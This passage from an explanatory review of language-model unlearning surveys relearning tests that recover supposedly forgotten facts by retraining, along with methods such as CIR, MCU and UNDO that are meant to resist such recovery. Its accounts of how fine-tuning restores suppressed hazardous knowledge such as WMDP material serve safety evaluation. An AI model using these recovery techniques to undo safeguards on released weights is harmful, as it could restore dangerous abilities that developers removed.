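| Erased the stored values | No | The other facts stay missing |
| Closed a separate gate for each fact | Yes | The other facts stay missing |

Relearning tests check real models for the first pattern. If the other facts return, they were still in the weights. If they don't, the model could match either of the last two rows.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

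Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. They use the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 (it was 1948). If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should look the same as they would have if the true answer had been 1949, apart from random variation in training. Write $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. The condition is

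$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. The definition covers only answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Like deep unlearning, this standard requires removing knowledge rather than data. If Camila Flores had had a different child, the facts about her husband and Wyatt's father would probably have been different too, so a model that kept those facts would fail the standard.

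Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model. A successful attack gives a lower bound on it, but a failed attack gives no upper bound. For example, if two answers are equally likely and someone can use the weights to pick the right one 90% of the time, the weights contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the answer, out of a possible 1.

Earlier relearning tests measured how many training steps or examples it took to bring the forgotten facts back. Deeb and Roger object that these tests had no reliable baseline for how quick a recovery had to be to count as evidence of hidden knowledge. Training on the forgotten facts may also teach them again. Deeb and Roger therefore choose facts for which knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others, and split them into two groups, $T$ and $V$. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on $T$, and test it on $V$.

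This test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and four sets of facts. Three sets contained facts the model had learned in pre-training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicate questions. The fourth contained invented names and birth years, which the model learned through fine-tuning. Each run used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for evaluation. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and evaluation used multiple-choice questions.

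The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Deeb and Roger scored the results with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

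For the facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because a model can score 25% by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which would still restore 79% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

Deeb and Roger also applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%. Retraining still recovered most of the dates, so weak unlearning doesn't explain the result.

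### The birthdays that did not come back

In an early version of the paper, retraining also recovered the invented birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. They fixed the dataset and repeated the experiment. The recovery rate was then below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it remained high for RMU.

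A recovery rate below 35% is roughly what complete removal would produce. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, its best accuracy on the held-out ones was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model with no stored knowledge of them would have a recovery rate of just over 30%.

Another experiment suggests that the test can detect birthdays that remain in the weights after unlearning. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half, so unlearning could not have changed the layers that had learned the facts. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays from the same dataset stayed at 82%. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The birthdays in the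 main experiment may therefore have been removed from the weights.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They warn that tests on facts learned in fine-tuning may overestimate how well unlearning works on facts learned in pre-training, and they recommend testing on pre-training facts.

TOFU and Eval-DU both use facts that the model learned in fine-tuning. If these are easier to remove than facts learned in pre-training, success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method could remove what a model learned about a real person in pre-training. Failures are more informative, because a method that leaves newly learned facts in place will probably leave older ones too. Most of the leaks from TOFU models in earlier sections are failures of this kind.

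However, the warning is based on one fine-tuning dataset. Unlike the facts in the other datasets, its facts were both invented and learned recently, and mixing invented facts into pre-training would show which difference matters. Its birthdays are also isolated numbers, whereas TOFU's twenty answers about an author are connected.

### Relearning from loosely related text

A model can recover TOFU's invented facts after unlearning. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make a Phi-1.5 model forget ten TOFU authors. They chose one book by each author, retrained the model only on question-answer pairs that did not mention that book, and tested whether the model could name it.

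One of the authors was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose books include "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". Hu and colleagues gave the unlearned model the first title and asked for another, and it answered "Tensor Law". After retraining on question-answer pairs about "Promise by the Seine", it answered "Le Petit Sultan". The retraining data did not contain that title, and a model would be very unlikely to guess it.

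They ran a similar test on a Llama 2 model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books by Eldan and Russinovich's method. They left every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" out of the retraining text. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model's answer was Emily before retraining and, correctly, Hermione Granger afterwards.

The retraining text does not have to come from the forget set. In another experiment, retraining on general information about the main characters, written by GPT-4, led a model to reproduce passages it had memorised from one of the novels and then unlearned. Hu and colleagues report that retraining on general, publicly available articles had a similar effect on models that had unlearned hazardous material.

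In both the TOFU and the Hermione tests, retraining after brief unlearning recovered the missing name or title in more than 70% of cases, but recovery became harder as unlearning went on. This helps reconcile these results with those for the birthdays. Facts from fine-tuning may be removable, but a method can make a model stop stating them well before it removes them. The connections between an author's books may also make them easier to recover than unrelated birthdays.

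*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives a rougher comparison, because its relearning test trained models on the forgotten TOFU pairs themselves. It reports that Llama 2 models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know" quickly regained the wording of the answers. Its own method, DareU, slowed the recovery but did not match a retrained model. Any model can learn facts it is trained on directly, so only the difference in relearning speed is evidence of knowledge left in the weights.

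### Removing what is specific to a fact

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that training on one fact can bring back another because most unlearning damages representations that many facts share. A model can become less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris because it has lost the fact, or because its representation of the word "capital" is damaged. By their measure, unlearning this sentence affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Retraining on other facts repairs the shared representations and so restores the target fact, as with the shared gate in the toy model.

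The CIR method first finds the directions in the model's internal states and in the gradients that are common to many texts. It removes them before calculating each update, so the update acts mainly on what is particular to the target fact.

Across 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang also found that forgetting survived retraining if it happened before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, while later forgetting was usually reversible. They offer this as the reason for the results of Deeb and Roger, who allowed a 5% decline in accuracy. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one measures loss and the other accuracy. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models and datasets.

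In a comparison of loss functions, the best loss on the model's outputs (its logits) stopped the model from recalling hazardous answers, but the model could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions. Losses on its internal states prevented both recall and recognition.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used Deeb and Roger's kind of split to test CIR and their own addition to it, MCU, on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). They found that a few directions account for most of the variation in a model's internal states. Gradient ascent mainly changed these dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change. With a simplified, linear model of training, they derive that after $s$ steps of retraining, the share of the change reversed along direction $k$ is about

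$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 s}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a positive constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. MCU therefore removes the dominant directions from the internal states before computing the unlearning loss.

The table shows accuracy on the held-out facts before and after retraining on the other facts. "MLP breaking" is Sondej and Yang's loss that pushes the outputs of the layers thought to store facts away from their original values.

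| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 33.0%, then 64.3% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0%, then 50.5% | 27.9%, then 47.6% | 30.7%, then 37.4% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3%, then 55.8% | 29.9%, then 58.8% | 27.0%, then 51.5% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2%, then 37.2% | 22.1%, then 29.7% | 32.7%, then 39.4% |
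| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9%, then 31.6% | 22.8%, then 26.4% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

All the methods look similar before retraining. Afterwards, the RMU model regained 91%, 64% and 91% of the original model's advantage over guessing on the three datasets, while the model unlearned with the last method in the table regained 20%, 4% and 14%. The latter also kept nearly all its general knowledge, scoring 63.8% to 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original. Xiao and colleagues report that MCU also helped on a Gemma and a Qwen model, while sharpness-aware minimisation, an older technique for making unlearning resist retraining, gave inconsistent results.

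These are the best results so far on facts from pre-training, but they expose a weakness in the test. Deeb and Roger warned that if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts may not recover the rest. CIR and MCU deliberately avoid changing what the facts share, so retraining on other facts is less likely to undo their effects whether or not the target facts are gone. Xiao and colleagues' formula also describes slow recovery rather than none, since its value approaches 1 for every direction with enough retraining. They also argue that even then an attacker could not reliably reconstruct the minor directions, because the gradients along them average out. They have not tested MCU against adversarial prompts or against storing the weights at lower precision.

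### Copying a model that never learned the material

An earlier section argued that the best target for an unlearned model is the full output distribution of a model retrained without the forget set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) tested whether matching that distribution also removes the knowledge from the weights.

Two experiments used small models trained from scratch, so that everything each model had seen was known. In one, a model with 100 million parameters learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the task was to make it forget Korean. A second model, the oracle, had the same design but learned only from the English. In the other experiment, a model with 300 million parameters learned all four arithmetic operations, and its oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

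Lee and colleagues then trained two students to copy each oracle's output distribution. One student started from the model trained on all the data, and the other from random weights. Training minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the oracle on text that included the material to forget, so both students learned how the oracle responded to Korean or to multiplication. The divergence fell close to zero for both, and in ordinary use they behaved almost exactly like a model that had never learned the material.

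Finally, the researchers trained both students and the oracle on the forgotten material for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and recording the best result at each stage. The student that started from the knowledgeable model relearned the material much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights relearned it at about the oracle's speed.

The language experiment used about 8 million tokens for relearning, less than 1% of the Korean in the original training. Some of the first student's improvement must have come from learning Korean anew, but the oracle was trained on the same tokens, so the difference between the two reflects what the first student's weights still contained.

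This is a counterexample to the idea that constraining the whole output distribution is enough to remove knowledge. The students had nearly the same outputs but very different amounts of hidden knowledge, so the outputs alone could not have determined what the weights contained. A poor target doesn't explain the result either, because Lee and colleagues had an oracle that real developers can only approximate.

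Maximum-entropy unlearning trains the model to give every token the same probability on the forget set, which is closer to the target that Yang and colleagues want. On arithmetic, it reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. Although this method constrains the outputs more completely, the model soon recovered multiplication and division when retrained, as did models unlearned with gradient difference.

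The experiment was limited to small models, and the students matched the oracle on samples of text rather than on every possible input. Korean and multiplication are also broad abilities, while most question-answer pairs contain single facts. A single fact might be easier to remove by training on outputs, as the repaired birthdays suggest.

### Paying for removal with computation

The student with random weights suggests a practical method. A developer can suppress the unwanted ability with any existing technique, then train a new network from scratch to copy the suppressed model, which is called distillation. The new network starts without the ability, and the outputs it is trained to copy don't demonstrate it.

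Lee and colleagues distilled models suppressed with gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU into fresh networks. In every case, the fresh network resisted relearning better than the suppressed model it had copied, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. It resisted less when the suppression step had left more of the ability behind. For arithmetic, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction, and its distilled version relearned faster than those from the other two methods.

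Training a network from scratch gives up the main attraction of unlearning, which is that it should be cheap. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the suppressed model instead of discarding it. The new starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to replace, and $\beta$ scales the noise. The damaged model then learns to copy the suppressed one. With larger values of $\alpha$, the model resists relearning better but takes longer to repair.

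At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It saves more on labelling, because the developer has to label only about 0.01% of the pre-training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. Companies that already distil large models into smaller ones could add the unlearning step with little extra computation.

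UNDO's advantage was smaller on a realistic model. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and WMDP, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they trained the damaged model too briefly, using only 0.015% as much text as its original pre-training.

In *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of the paper's authors goes further and doubts that any method that uses little compute can remove an ability robustly. The essay argues that training doesn't store abilities in separate compartments, so removing one means rebuilding structures that support many others. CIR took under three seconds of GPU time per fact, which seems to contradict this, but a few hundred facts may be much easier to isolate than a language. Sondej and Yang also tested CIR by retraining on other facts, while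 Lee and colleagues retrained on the forgotten ability itself. Testing CIR against a model trained on filtered data would make the comparison fairer.

### How much a relearning test can prove

Relearning tests may teach the model what it had forgotten. Deeb and Roger control for this by testing facts that were not in the retraining data, and Lee and colleagues do so by giving the same training to a model that never knew the material. A test with neither control, such as one that only counts the steps to recovery, is hard to interpret.

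The first control requires independent facts, which are hard to find. To get them, Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. They say such a split is impractical for a general ability like writing code. TOFU has the same problem on a smaller scale. Retraining on the fact that Hsiao Yun-Hwa comes from Taiwan could help a model guess other facts about her, so a correct guess would not prove that those facts had stayed in the weights. Retraining the reference model on the same pairs addresses this by showing how often it guesses right.

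One failed attempt to recover knowledge is weak evidence that it was removed, because the result also depends on how hard the tester tried. Deeb and Roger examined a model that its developers had designed to resist fine-tuning, and recovered its knowledge after searching a wide range of learning rates.

Removing the knowledge may not be necessary. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that making information hard enough to reach could be sufficient for safety, though they worry that developers tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach. If a company runs a model on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, nobody outside the company can do the retraining used in these experiments. If the company later publishes the weights or offers fine-tuning as a service, outsiders can retrain the model, and suppression that was adequate before may fail even though the model hasn't changed.

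### What would count as removal

Each purpose calls for a different comparison.

| Purpose | What would count as success | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping information from users of a hosted model | Revealing answers are rarer than an agreed limit | Ask varied questions many times, and include fine-tuning if customers can do it |
| Removing the influence of particular data | The model behaves like one retrained without the data, before and after further training | Give both models the same questions and the same retraining |
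| Making a private fact unrecoverable | The weights and the answers to related questions don't help anyone guess it | Retrain on independent facts, then ask direct and related questions |
| Publishing a model without a hazardous ability | Restoring the ability takes about as much data and computation as teaching it to a model trained on filtered data | Retrain both models with several learning rates and budgets |

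Suppression can satisfy only the first of these. A model that still knows the deleted fact from another source can pass the second but fails the third. The last row doesn't require that the ability be impossible to restore, since anyone with enough data could teach it to a model that never had it.
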